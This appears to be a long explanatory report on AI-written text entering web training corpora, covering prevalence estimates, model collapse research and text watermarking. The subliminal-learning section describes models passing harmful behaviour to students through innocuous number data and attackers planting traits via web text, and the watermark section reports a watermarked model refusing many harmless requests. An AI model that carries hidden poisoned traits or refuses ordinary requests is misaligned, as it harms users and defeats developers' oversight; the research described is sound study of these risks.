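# Keeping AI-Generated Text Out of Training Corpora: Watermarks, Detectors, Provenance Records and What Gene-Flow Monitoring Teaches

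## How AI-written text reaches training corpora, and how much there is

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, its training corpus. Much of that text comes from the public web. Language models have written a growing part of the web since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so developers who collect new pages now collect the output of earlier models along with human writing. Researchers fear this will lead to model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety when models train repeatedly on earlier models' output. Engineers and lawmakers have proposed several ways to find synthetic text (text written wholly or largely by a language model) and keep it out of training corpora. How well any of them could work depends on how synthetic text gets in and how much of it there is.

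Developers deliberately add some synthetic text to a corpus, such as exercises, rephrased web pages and worked mathematics problems that they have models write. They know which model produced each document and can reweight or delete it later. Synthetic text that arrives unlabelled among ordinary web pages is harder to deal with. A corpus's contamination share is the fraction of it that is synthetic text its builder did not knowingly include. Contamination matters mainly for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model is trained on web text in bulk. Later stages mostly use newly generated data or data from simulated environments, as Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*.

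### From web page to corpus

A plumbing firm might post a page of chatbot-written advice on frozen pipes. About once a month, Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose archive goes back to 2008, sends a crawler across the public web to save the pages it reaches. If the crawler finds the plumbing firm's page, it stores the full HTML with the address and time of capture. It cannot get behind logins, and some publishers block it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that 71 crawls between 2019 and 2026 averaged 2.74 billion captures each, of which about 1.59 billion yielded at least 500 characters of readable text.

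A corpus builder then filters the crawl. The pipeline for FineWeb, a large public corpus, drops unwanted web addresses, extracts the main text, identifies the language, applies quality rules and removes near-duplicates. Other builders have borrowed this recipe. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) adapts it to Arabic and filters addresses with a blacklist of sites and keywords. Most of the quality rules are crude. One rule in *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mainly of machine text, discards any page with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) lists others, such as dropping pages with fewer than three sentences and keeping only lines of at least five words. Some builders also use a small model to score each page for quality.

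The plumber's page has a good chance of passing all of this because it is grammatical, a sensible length and not repeated word for word on any other page. None of the rules concerns authorship. If the firm had put a "written with AI" notice in the page footer, text extraction would probably have removed it with the rest of the footer.

A page captured by a crawler may still be filtered out before it reaches a training corpus. In *FLUX* (2026), a paper on filtering methods, adding the standard page-level filters to a pipeline removed 44.8% of its tokens, the word fragments that models process. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traces one page from a crawl into the FineWeb corpus. The page came from Nepenthes, a tool that site owners use to trap AI crawlers in a maze of machine-made pages, and its text was gibberish from a Markov chain, a far cruder generator than a language model. Two crawls held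 36 captures of such pages, but only one maze page appeared among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls. Its timestamp matched the Common Crawl capture to the second, and FineWeb's language filter had rated it English with a confidence of 0.985. A reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline kept only 3.0% of the archived maze pages, but fluent prose from a modern chatbot has far fewer of the flaws that these filters detect.

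### Error rates and base rates

Nothing in a crawl reliably records who wrote a page, so estimates of how much synthetic text the web holds depend on detectors, programs that judge from the text alone whether a model wrote it. A later section explains how they work. A detector's false positive rate is the share of human text it wrongly flags. Its catch rate is the share of synthetic text it flags, and its miss rate is the share it fails to flag. The base rate is the share of the text being checked that is synthetic.

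Suppose a detector with a false positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 10% scans 1,000 pages, 100 of them synthetic. It flags 90 synthetic pages and 18 of the 900 human ones. One in six of these 108 flags is wrong, and the flagged share of 10.8% is close to the true 10%. If only 10 of the 1,000 pages are synthetic, the same detector flags 9 of them and about 20 human pages. Roughly two in three flags are then wrong, and the flagged share is nearly three times the true share.

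### The Pew estimate

In August 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, published *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), which gives an estimate for the English-language web. The researchers drew 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 pages in all. They scored the text with Open Pangram, the company Pangram's detector with downloadable weights, on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully synthetic). They counted every page that scored 0.2 or more, a threshold low enough to include human pages that a model had substantially edited. Ten percent of the July 2026 pages met this threshold.

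As a check, the team ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial detector. The two detectors agreed on 96% of them, but most of that agreement would be expected by chance because both label nearly every page human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. The check is also not fully independent. Visokay and colleagues found that a later commercial Pangram model and the open one tend to miss the same texts.

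The flagged share varied widely by type of web address:

| Domain | Flagged, first half of 2021 | Flagged, 2026 | Pages sampled, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.09% | 9.35% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.83% | 4.59% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.57% | 1.03% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.41% | 0.76% | 669 |

The .gov figure for 2026 comes down to five flagged pages, so its apparent rise since 2021 means little.

A crawl mixes new pages with ones that predate ChatGPT. When Bestvater and colleagues looked only at July 2026 pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the flagged share rose to 35%. The crawler records when it fetched a page, which may be years after someone wrote it, so the team relied on an optional publication-date field in the HTML. Only 10 to 15% of pages had one. Publishing software for news sites and blogs tends to fill it in automatically, but home pages, shop listings and forum threads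 often lack it.

The 35% therefore rests on at most about 1,500 pages, and they lean towards articles, which people readily use chatbots to write. Pew Research Center cautions that dated pages are not a random subset of the web. If 35% of all recent pages were synthetic and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of older ones, an overall figure of 10% would mean that only about a quarter of the crawl was recent. If recent pages make up more of the crawl than that, the detector must flag undated recent pages less often than dated ones.

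### Correcting for the detector's errors

Hardly any page that Common Crawl saved in 2021 can be synthetic, yet Open Pangram flagged about 1% of those on .com. Pew Research Center treats these early flags as likely mistakes, since the commercial detector flagged very few pages from the same years. That makes them a usable estimate of the false positive rate, and with it one can correct the headline figure. Let *t* be the true share of synthetic pages, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false positive rate. The flagged share *p* is then the synthetic pages that the detector catches plus the human pages that it wrongly flags:

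p = c × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for *t* gives what epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

t = (p − f) / (c − f)

With *p* at 10% and *f* at 1%, the true share depends only on the catch rate. In tests by Pangram, the open detector missed between 0 and 6.2% of synthetic texts, depending on the test set. The highest miss rate gives a catch rate of 93.8% and a true share of 0.09 / 0.928, or 9.7%, which is close to *p* because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. However, Visokay and colleagues measured a catch rate of only 72% for the same detector on RAID, a public benchmark of text from many generators. That gives a true share of 0.09 / 0.71, or 12.7%. Neither catch rate is quite right here, because each was measured at a different threshold from Pew's.

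When few pages are AI-written, false positives make up a large share of the pages flagged. The detector flagged an average of just under 0.5% of .edu pages in 2021, so close to half of the 1.03% flagged in 2026 is probably error. The correction also assumes that the detector flags human-written pages as often in 2026 as it did in 2021, which could be wrong if people have picked up phrasing from chatbots.

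Visokay and colleagues applied a much fuller version of this correction. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages, each with at least 500 characters of main text, and scored them with Open Pangram, adding a second detector, Binoculars, for pages containing English. They estimated false positive rates from 30 crawls that predate 2022, separately for different kinds of page, and took catch rates from labelled benchmarks. The early crawls were essential because Open Pangram's threshold, set to produce 1% false positives on benchmark text, produced 4.5% on real English pages from before 2022. The errors clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. After correction, the team estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, as did 32.8% of pages only in English.

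That last figure, 32.8%, is more than three times Pew's 10%, though it comes from the same archive and the same detector one month later. Part of the gap arises because the 32.8% excludes pages with too little text. Across all crawls and languages, 58% of captures had enough text to qualify. If that held for English pages and none of the shorter ones were synthetic, the share would fall to about 19% of all English captures. Pew's 10% would still be consistent with this only if its detector missed about half of the synthetic pages. That is possible, since Pew's threshold flagged far fewer old human pages and so was probably stricter, and a stricter threshold misses more synthetic pages. Pew also scored the whole body text of each page, including menus and other boilerplate that may dilute the signal, while Visokay and colleagues removed them.

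The higher estimate is also uncertain, because the study has no labelled sample of synthetic web pages. Its catch rates come from benchmarks, several of which consist largely of text from 2023 models. A change in the catch rate on live pages would be indistinguishable from a change in the amount of synthetic text. The quoted interval of 22.9 to 24.4% is narrow because the model limits how far the catch rate can move. Together, the two studies support only a rough estimate that between a tenth and a third of English pages are synthetic.

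### New pages and the web as a whole

Other estimates are higher because they count only new pages. Dolezal and colleagues sampled the Internet Archive, another large store of saved pages, aiming for 10,000 addresses for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They treated the date of each address's first capture as its publication date, took at most one address per host, and kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, Pangram's commercial detector classed about 35% of the sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, a figure not corrected for the detector's errors. The cap of one address per host gives a tiny site the same weight as a major newspaper. That probably raises the figure, since Visokay and colleagues found synthetic text most common on the least-linked domains.

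The highest figures come from *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, published by the search-marketing firm Graphite in October 2025. Graphite sampled 43,000 English pages from Common Crawl, all with article markup, a publication date and at least 100 words. It counted a page as synthetic if a detector called Surfer classified more than half of the text as AI-written. The synthetic share of new articles had levelled off near half by May 2024, and synthetic articles overtook human ones in November 2024. Surfer flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of 6,009 articles Graphite generated with GPT-4o.

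Graphite has since replaced that study with *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), which averages three detectors over 55,400 articles and puts the AI-written share at 49.9% for the first quarter of 2026. Its estimates are on average 3.3 percentage points lower than the old ones. Correcting for Graphite's own error rates changes the share only slightly, to 49.6%. But Graphite measured the miss rates on unedited articles that it had prompted itself, which is close to the easiest test for a detector. The sample is also biased because, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) pointed out, paywalled sites whose articles are presumably human-written often block Common Crawl.

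| Source | Pages counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in a crawl, old and new | July 2026 | 10% flagged |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with 500 characters of text, old and new | August 2026 | 24% after correction |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, one address per host | Mid-2025 | About 35% flagged |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 49.9% flagged |

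The estimates differ mostly because the teams counted different things. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (2026) notes that Pew's sample includes forums, home pages and category pages, where people have little use for a chatbot, while Graphite's contains only articles and lists. Graphite also requires a model to have written most of the article, while the others count AI editing too. Graphite's plateau is compatible with a continued rise in the synthetic share of the whole web, which grows as long as the share among new pages exceeds the share among existing ones. Visokay and colleagues found the overall share rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before.

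None of these numbers measures exactly what someone building a corpus needs to know. Three of the four cover only English. The information page for Pangram's open detector, *editlens_Llama-3.2-3B*, lists English as its only language, and when Visokay and colleagues tried the detector on other languages, it detected 36% of synthetic benchmark texts. Their estimate of 17.0% for pages with no English depends heavily on that single pooled detection rate and doesn't describe any particular language.

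The estimates also count pages or sites, but models train on tokens. Visokay and colleagues put the synthetic share at 30.2% for pages of 300 words or more and 15.2% for those under 150. Long pages hold most of the words, so the share of words on AI-involved pages is probably nearer 30% than 24%. A page counts even if a model only edited it, so people wrote some of those words.

None of the four studies checked which of its pages would pass a corpus builder's filters, and filtering could raise or lower the share of synthetic text. Synthetic text is most common on the least-linked domains (27.5% of pages, against 11.6% on the most central ones), so a builder who favours well-known sites will take in less of it. Filters that select for clean, complete prose of a decent length may increase its share. A later section covers the rise of detector scores in released corpora.

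## Whether unlabelled AI text harms the models trained on it

If between a tenth and a third of the English pages in a new crawl are synthetic, a developer who does nothing about them will train the next model partly on the output of earlier ones. The most often predicted harm is model collapse. Researchers have produced it many times in small experiments but disagree about whether developers train large models under similar conditions.

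### How collapse works

A language model learns from a finite sample, and samples miss rare things. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 documents covers a few common subjects and 100 rare ones, and each rare subject accounts for one in a thousand documents that people write. The chance that the corpus misses a given rare subject is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A model trained only on this corpus will never write about the 37 or so missing subjects. If its output makes up the whole of the next corpus, those subjects cannot return, and more of the remaining ones can be missed in a similar way. On average, about 53 of the 100 are gone after two rounds, 73 after five and 84 after ten. By then the remaining rare subjects average about six times their original share.

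Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace collapse mainly to sampling error of the kind just described, but a neural network also adds errors of its own. It may be unable to represent the real pattern, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, and the training procedure can introduce biases. Each new model is trained on its predecessor's mistakes, so the mistakes compound. In early collapse the model loses rare material, and by late collapse its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety.

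The team tested this on OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. They split the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next generation on the result. Perplexity on real articles rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original articles, but the damage was minor when they mixed in a random tenth of the originals at every generation. The first model gave a muddled but relevant reply to a prompt about medieval church towers, while by generation nine the reply was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

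The design probably made the damage worse. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so removes unusual wording on its own. In the harsher version, each generation's text also replaced all earlier text.

### Keeping the old text

Old crawls remain available after new ones come out, and developers have tended to add text to their training sets. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested both replacing old text and adding to it. They trained series of small models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and after each round had the latest model write a new set of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, prediction error rose from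 round to round. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, error stayed level or fell. The larger training sets do not explain this, because models trained on purely synthetic sets that grew at the same pace still got worse over the rounds, though more slowly than when stories were replaced.

The mathematics of a simple case, linear regression, shows why. If the first model's error is E, replacing the data every time gives an error of n × E after n rounds. When data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, and the error is

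E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.64 × E. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, found the same contrast in other settings and also tried a compromise. Text accumulated, but each new model trained on a fixed-size sample of it, as it might if the developer's computing budget stayed the same. Performance then declined slowly.

In these accumulation experiments no new human text arrives after the first round, whereas people are still writing for the web. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analysed corpora that mix fresh human text with the latest model's output, without labels. For a simple next-word model and a corpus of constant size and composition, the long-run error is approximately

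R = R₀ / (1 − s²)

where R₀ is the error of a model trained only on human text and s is the synthetic share. With a 10% share, error ends up 1% higher. With a third it is 12.5% higher, and with 90% it is more than five times as high. If the corpus keeps growing and the human share stays above some minimum, the error shrinks towards zero. Accumulating old text without fresh human text can prevent deterioration but cannot bring that improvement. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also shows that a corpus must grow faster if the models have a systematic bias.

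### What a small share costs

These results suggest that a modest amount of contamination does little harm. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a bleaker conclusion, that even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its corpus grows. In their simplest case, linear regression with plenty of data, the error on real data is approximately

error = σ² × d / n + p² × c²

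Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of quantities the model has to estimate, σ² the noise in the data, p the share of the data that is synthetic, and c² a measure of how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. Adding data shrinks only the first term, so the total cannot fall below the second.

The floor can be very low. If σ² and c² both equal 1, the floor is 0.0001 at 1% contamination, and the first term falls that far only with 10,000 examples per estimated quantity. At 10% contamination, the floor is 0.01, which the first term reaches with 100 examples per quantity. Cutting contamination from 10% to 1% lowers the floor a hundredfold because the formula squares the contaminated share.

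The disagreement comes from different assumptions about the errors in synthetic text. Bakshi and Chakraborty assume that the model generating the text makes only sampling errors, which shrink as its own training corpus grows. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a mismatch with human text that does not shrink. Chatbot prose probably has some of this fixed mismatch, because developers train chatbots to answer in a helpful house style, and collecting more web text will not make that style match how people write.

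Human-written text such as spam could also produce this floor, because Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any data whose distribution differs from that of the real data. In their language experiment, small GPT-2 models improved more slowly when the corpus included synthetic stories but did not reach the plateau the theory predicts, which the team expects to appear with more data. The "real" stories in that experiment, like those in TinyStories, came from a language model, so neither study measured a departure from human writing.

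### Tests on larger models

*FineWeb*, a 2024 report by the model and dataset host Hugging Face, describes how the company built the FineWeb corpus and includes an early test on actual crawls. The team trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots, using 27 billion tokens per model. Models trained on some crawls scored much better on benchmarks than others, and those trained on the last few crawls did well. To see whether synthetic text might be involved, the team counted seven words and phrases common in ChatGPT's output, including "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was roughly flat until spring 2023 and then climbed steeply. Hugging Face concluded that synthetic text at least did not seem to harm the newest crawls drastically.

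The phrase count does not measure how much text is synthetic, since people also write "delve" and many chatbot-written pages contain none of the seven phrases. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of synthetic text from that of other differences between crawls. The newest crawls may have been better for other reasons while their synthetic pages did some harm. Hugging Face found no conclusive explanation for the differences in quality and left open whether the result would hold for much larger training runs.

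Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, ran larger and better controlled tests, though on synthetic text they generated for the purpose. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. The corpora combined unfiltered Common Crawl text with either web pages that a model had rewritten or textbook chapters that it had written around keywords from the crawl.

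| Synthetic text | Alone, compared with Common Crawl | Mixed with Common Crawl | Best share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages rewritten in clear prose | No significant advantage | Better at one-third and at two-thirds | About 30% |
| Pages rewritten as questions and answers | No significant advantage | Better at one-third and at two-thirds | About 50% in small runs, nearer 30% in large ones |
| Textbook chapters | Notably worse | Better at one-third after about 20 billion tokens, worse at two-thirds | Often under 5% in small runs, higher in large ones |

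With large data budgets, models trained on a corpus that was one-third rewritten pages reached a given prediction error five to ten times faster than models trained on plain Common Crawl. Some of that speedup is probably due to the Common Crawl pages being unfiltered, since rewriting cleans up text much as a quality filter does. Larger generators did not reliably produce better training text, and text from a model with 70 billion parameters was no better than text from one with 8 billion. So better chatbots will not necessarily write web pages that are better for training.

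The results apply only loosely to the open web. A human page polished with a chatbot resembles the rewritten pages, while advice on frozen pipes generated from a one-line prompt is closer to the textbook chapters. A developer who collects both without labels can't control which type of AI text enters the corpus or in what proportion. Kang and colleagues also tested only a single round of training, and their largest runs used about one seventy-fifth as many tokens as Llama 3's training did.

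### What average error hides

Most of these tests score models by average prediction error, which barely rises when a model gets worse at predicting rare material. Suppose a subject makes up 0.1% of the test text and a model's error on it doubles from 5 to 10. If nothing else changes, the average error rises from 3.000 to 3.005.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Some researchers mean any rise in average error, some mean error that grows without limit, and others mean the disappearance of rare material. When an image model's error doubled and then levelled off in one experiment, one team called the result collapse and another called it evidence that collapse is avoidable. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation studies, think developers can readily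 avoid the catastrophic versions, but they regard the loss of rare material and variety as a real threat.

Some evidence supports that concern even where average error looks acceptable. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let data accumulate for models that generate faces, the models kept major variations such as gender but stopped producing glasses and accessories. Kang and colleagues found a slightly narrower vocabulary in their synthetic text than in Common Crawl. Visokay and colleagues expect that, on the web, earlier models will shape the style and norms of later ones.

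Synthetic text can also repeat the same error many times. A popular chatbot could put one mistake about frozen pipes on thousands of pages in different words. FineWeb's duplicate filter looks for documents whose five-word sequences are at least 75% similar, so it would miss most of these pages, and a later model would be trained on what looked like wide agreement. Existing theory is of limited use for predicting how common this will be. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that formal analyses follow a single chain of models, while in practice thousands of models draw on shared corpora and add to them. Mixing their output should dilute one model's quirks, but not the mistakes that many models share.

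*Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) models the feedback problem as a game. A learner sees valid sentences from an unknown language and must eventually produce new valid ones, while an adversary can feed the learner's earlier output back to it, including its mistakes. If some fixed number of examples is enough for every language under consideration, the learner can succeed despite the feedback. Under weaker guarantees, the learner can handle some collections of languages only without feedback. Because the adversary is a worst case, the result shows that such feedback can do lasting damage, but it doesn't show that ordinary web text will.

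### Traits carried by innocuous text

Models can also pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any output that broke the number format and fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, according to the full results in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026).

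Harmful behaviour spread the same way. The team fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers on other subjects too. A student trained on numbers this teacher generated gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. Neither the researchers nor the language models they used as classifiers could reliably find the traits in the data, so filtering by content may not remove them.

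The effect occurs only when teacher and student start from the same or closely matching parameters. Cloud and colleagues proved that, from a shared starting point, one small training step on any of the teacher's output generally moves the student towards the teacher. Training on numbers generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably affect Alibaba's Qwen2.5. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and another open model, OLMo, in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered unrelated questions, and training on those answers improved letter counting in a student based on the same model. A student based on a different model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

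Even within one model, the effect can be fragile. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that it depends on the few tokens where teachers with different traits would produce different tokens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tie it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters fixed. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and it weakened when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with its training instructions, but in 12.9% with no instructions, close to the original model's 8.9%. "Artifact" may be too strong a word, since Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tuned the models in their main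 experiments.

A model trained from scratch on web text does not share its starting parameters with any chatbot, and it learns from the output of many different models. Accidental transfer of hidden traits in pre-training therefore looks unlikely. It is more plausible when someone fine-tunes an open-weight model on recent web pages, some of which that model wrote. Cloud and colleagues also warn that an attacker could plant traits by manipulating web text.

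### When to exclude synthetic text and when to limit it

Severe collapse happens only when a corpus has little or no human text. A builder can prevent it by keeping old text and adding new human writing, without finding every synthetic page. In the simple language model studied in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), training on synthetic text alone always causes collapse, but a builder who also has human text can avoid it just by limiting the amount of synthetic text.

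A limit is also the sensible response to slower gains from more data, because the first large cut in contamination brings most of the benefit. Removing the last 1% would help only a developer with so much data that the remaining contamination noticeably limits further gains, and it would also discard human pages that a detector wrongly flags. But even a loose limit requires a way to tell which pages are synthetic. Kang and colleagues could set a 30% share because they had generated the synthetic text themselves.

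To limit lost variety and repeated errors, developers need to select which pages they train on. A developer worried about rare subjects gains more from keeping the human-written pages that cover them than from deleting another chatbot page on a common subject such as frozen pipes. Developers also need to check pages for accuracy, whoever wrote them, so that models don't learn the same mistakes.

The case for excluding all AI text is strongest in two narrower settings. The first is fine-tuning on web text, where a developer has reason to keep out text written by the same model or its close relatives, because a content filter may miss the traits that text carries. The second is the held-out human text that developers use to test their models. If AI text gets into it, a model can score better by resembling earlier chatbots, and its score no longer fully reflects any loss of the variety found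 in human writing.

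## Watermarks placed in text as it is generated

Providers can help identify synthetic pages by watermarking text as a model generates it. A watermark is a statistical signal that anyone with the provider's secret key can later test for. The signal is in the choice of words, so it survives copying and text extraction, unlike a notice in a page footer.

### The green-list method

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. After "A frozen pipe can", a model might give "burst" a probability of 50%, "crack" 30% and "split" 20%. Any of the three would fit, so the choice among them can carry a watermark.

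Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known method in 2023. A scrambling function combines the secret key with the preceding token or tokens to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then raises the raw score of every green token by a fixed amount before drawing the next token. With an increase of 2, the probability of a green "burst" would rise from 50% to 88% if both alternatives were red. The lists change as the preceding tokens change, so no word is always green.

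To check a text, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens, which does not require the model itself. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, give the usual test statistic:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In a text of 200 tokens with γ at 0.5, about 100 tokens should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If 130 are green, z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. Chance alone produces a score that high in about one text in 90,000, if each token's colour is independent of the others.

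### Keeping the average output unchanged

The green-list method alters the model's probabilities, which can make the text slightly worse. Other methods leave the probabilities unchanged and replace the random numbers used to draw each token. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but someone who knows pi can recognise the sequence afterwards.

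The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the first such method in 2022, now usually called the Gumbel method after a probability distribution. The key and the preceding tokens give every token in the vocabulary a number r between 0 and 1. If p is the token's probability, the software picks the token with the largest value of

r^(1/p)

Suppose r is 0.4 for "burst", 0.9 for "crack" and 0.6 for "split". The values are then 0.16, 0.70 and 0.08, so the model writes "crack". Across many keys, the model still picks "burst" half the time, "crack" 30% and "split" 20%, exactly as in an ordinary draw, but the words it picks tend to have high values of r. A detector adds up −ln(1 − r) over all the tokens. "Crack" adds 2.3 to this sum, while tokens in text unrelated to the key add 1 on average.

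The drawback is that the same key and prompt always produce the same answer. Everyone who asked a chatbot the same question about frozen pipes could publish the same page. Providers can avoid this by varying the starting point of the random numbers, but Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that the guarantee covers only one response at a time. With one fixed key, repeated answers to a prompt become more alike than they would otherwise be.

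Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token by a tournament. The software draws several candidates from the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear more than once. It scores each candidate using the key and the preceding tokens, then compares the candidates in small groups and keeps the highest scorer from each group for the next round. With groups of two, three rounds reduce eight candidates to one. More rounds make the watermark stronger. One configuration leaves the probabilities of a single response unchanged, and another distorts them slightly to make the signal clearer. The simplest detector recomputes the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them.

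Google tested SynthID-Text on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between watermarked and ordinary text. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google ran the evaluation itself and published only aggregate results. The ratings are good evidence that users find the watermark acceptable, but they don't measure how often it could be detected in text on a web page.

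OpenAI's method, textGrain, limits how far the key can determine the choice of tokens, so some ordinary randomness remains and repeated prompts still get varied answers. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, calculated how much harder this makes detection in theory when people have edited most of the text. They considered a text of 10,000 tokens in which the most likely token has a probability of about 90% at each step. In the basic version of their mathematical model, textGrain becomes undetectable when fewer than roughly 10% of the tokens keep the mark, and the Gumbel method when fewer than roughly 3% do. These figures are only orders of magnitude, because the theory concerns very long texts and ignores constant factors.

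### Effects on how models behave

A provider will hesitate to use a watermark that makes its model worse. Verma and colleagues applied the green-list and Gumbel methods to several open-weight models and found that truthfulness fell in all four models in their main test, and fell further under the green-list method. Effects on safety differed by model. Phi-3-Mini refused many more harmless requests (14.2% for the green-list method and 43.5% for the Gumbel method), while Qwen2-7B refused fewer of them and gave slightly more unsafe answers. Most of the damage was undone by generating two to four watermarked responses and keeping the one that a separate scoring model rated highest.

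The Gumbel result is surprising because that method preserves a model's average behaviour across keys. Verma and colleagues attribute it to the way a key constrains the random choices in a particular response. If so, the effect depends on the key, and an ordinary change of random seed might change the same scores. Nemecek and colleagues compared the effect of SynthID-Text with that of a new seed on two open-weight models. The watermark affected prose no more than a new seed did. On code, one model's correctness fell by about three percentage points, while the other's showed no measurable drop. They could not test Gemini or Claude because neither model's developer has released matching outputs with and without the watermark.

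### One key against a whole crawl

If people had written all of the roughly 2.7 billion pages in an average Common Crawl snapshot, a scan with one key and a cutoff of z = 4.2 would flag about 30,000 of them by chance. Reducing the expected number of false flags to one would require a cutoff of about 6.2. To be flagged, a 200-token page would then need 144 green tokens instead of 130 (65%), while a page that was still 65% green would need to be about 430 tokens long.

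Losing 30,000 human pages would hardly matter to a corpus builder. By comparison, a statistical detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag 27 million human pages. False positives matter more to someone who means to accuse a writer. OpenAI built a text watermark some years ago but did not release it. According to the technology news site The Decoder, one of the concerns the company gave in 2024 was that even a low error rate produces many misidentifications across a large volume of text.

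The figure of 30,000 is also an average over all possible keys, whereas a provider uses one key on a lot of text. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, tested 1,000 random keys for each of several methods on 12 collections of unwatermarked text, with cutoffs set for 1% false positives. The green-list method's false positive rate, averaged over keys, never exceeded 0.90%, but on the worst collection 14.7% of its keys flagged more than 1.5% of the passages. Human texts share common phrases, so a key that happens to put many common word pairs on its green lists will raise the green count in all of them. If such a key shifts every score by the same amount, a shift that raises a 1% false positive rate to 1.5% would roughly double the 30,000.

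SynthID-Text and textGrain use the four preceding tokens, and a particular run of four tokens recurs much less often than a single word. On the worst collection, 5.1% of keys exceeded 1.5% with the simple averaging detector for SynthID-Text, compared with 4.5% for textGrain. The textGrain figure relies on Dao and colleagues' reconstruction of the detector, because OpenAI has not published it.

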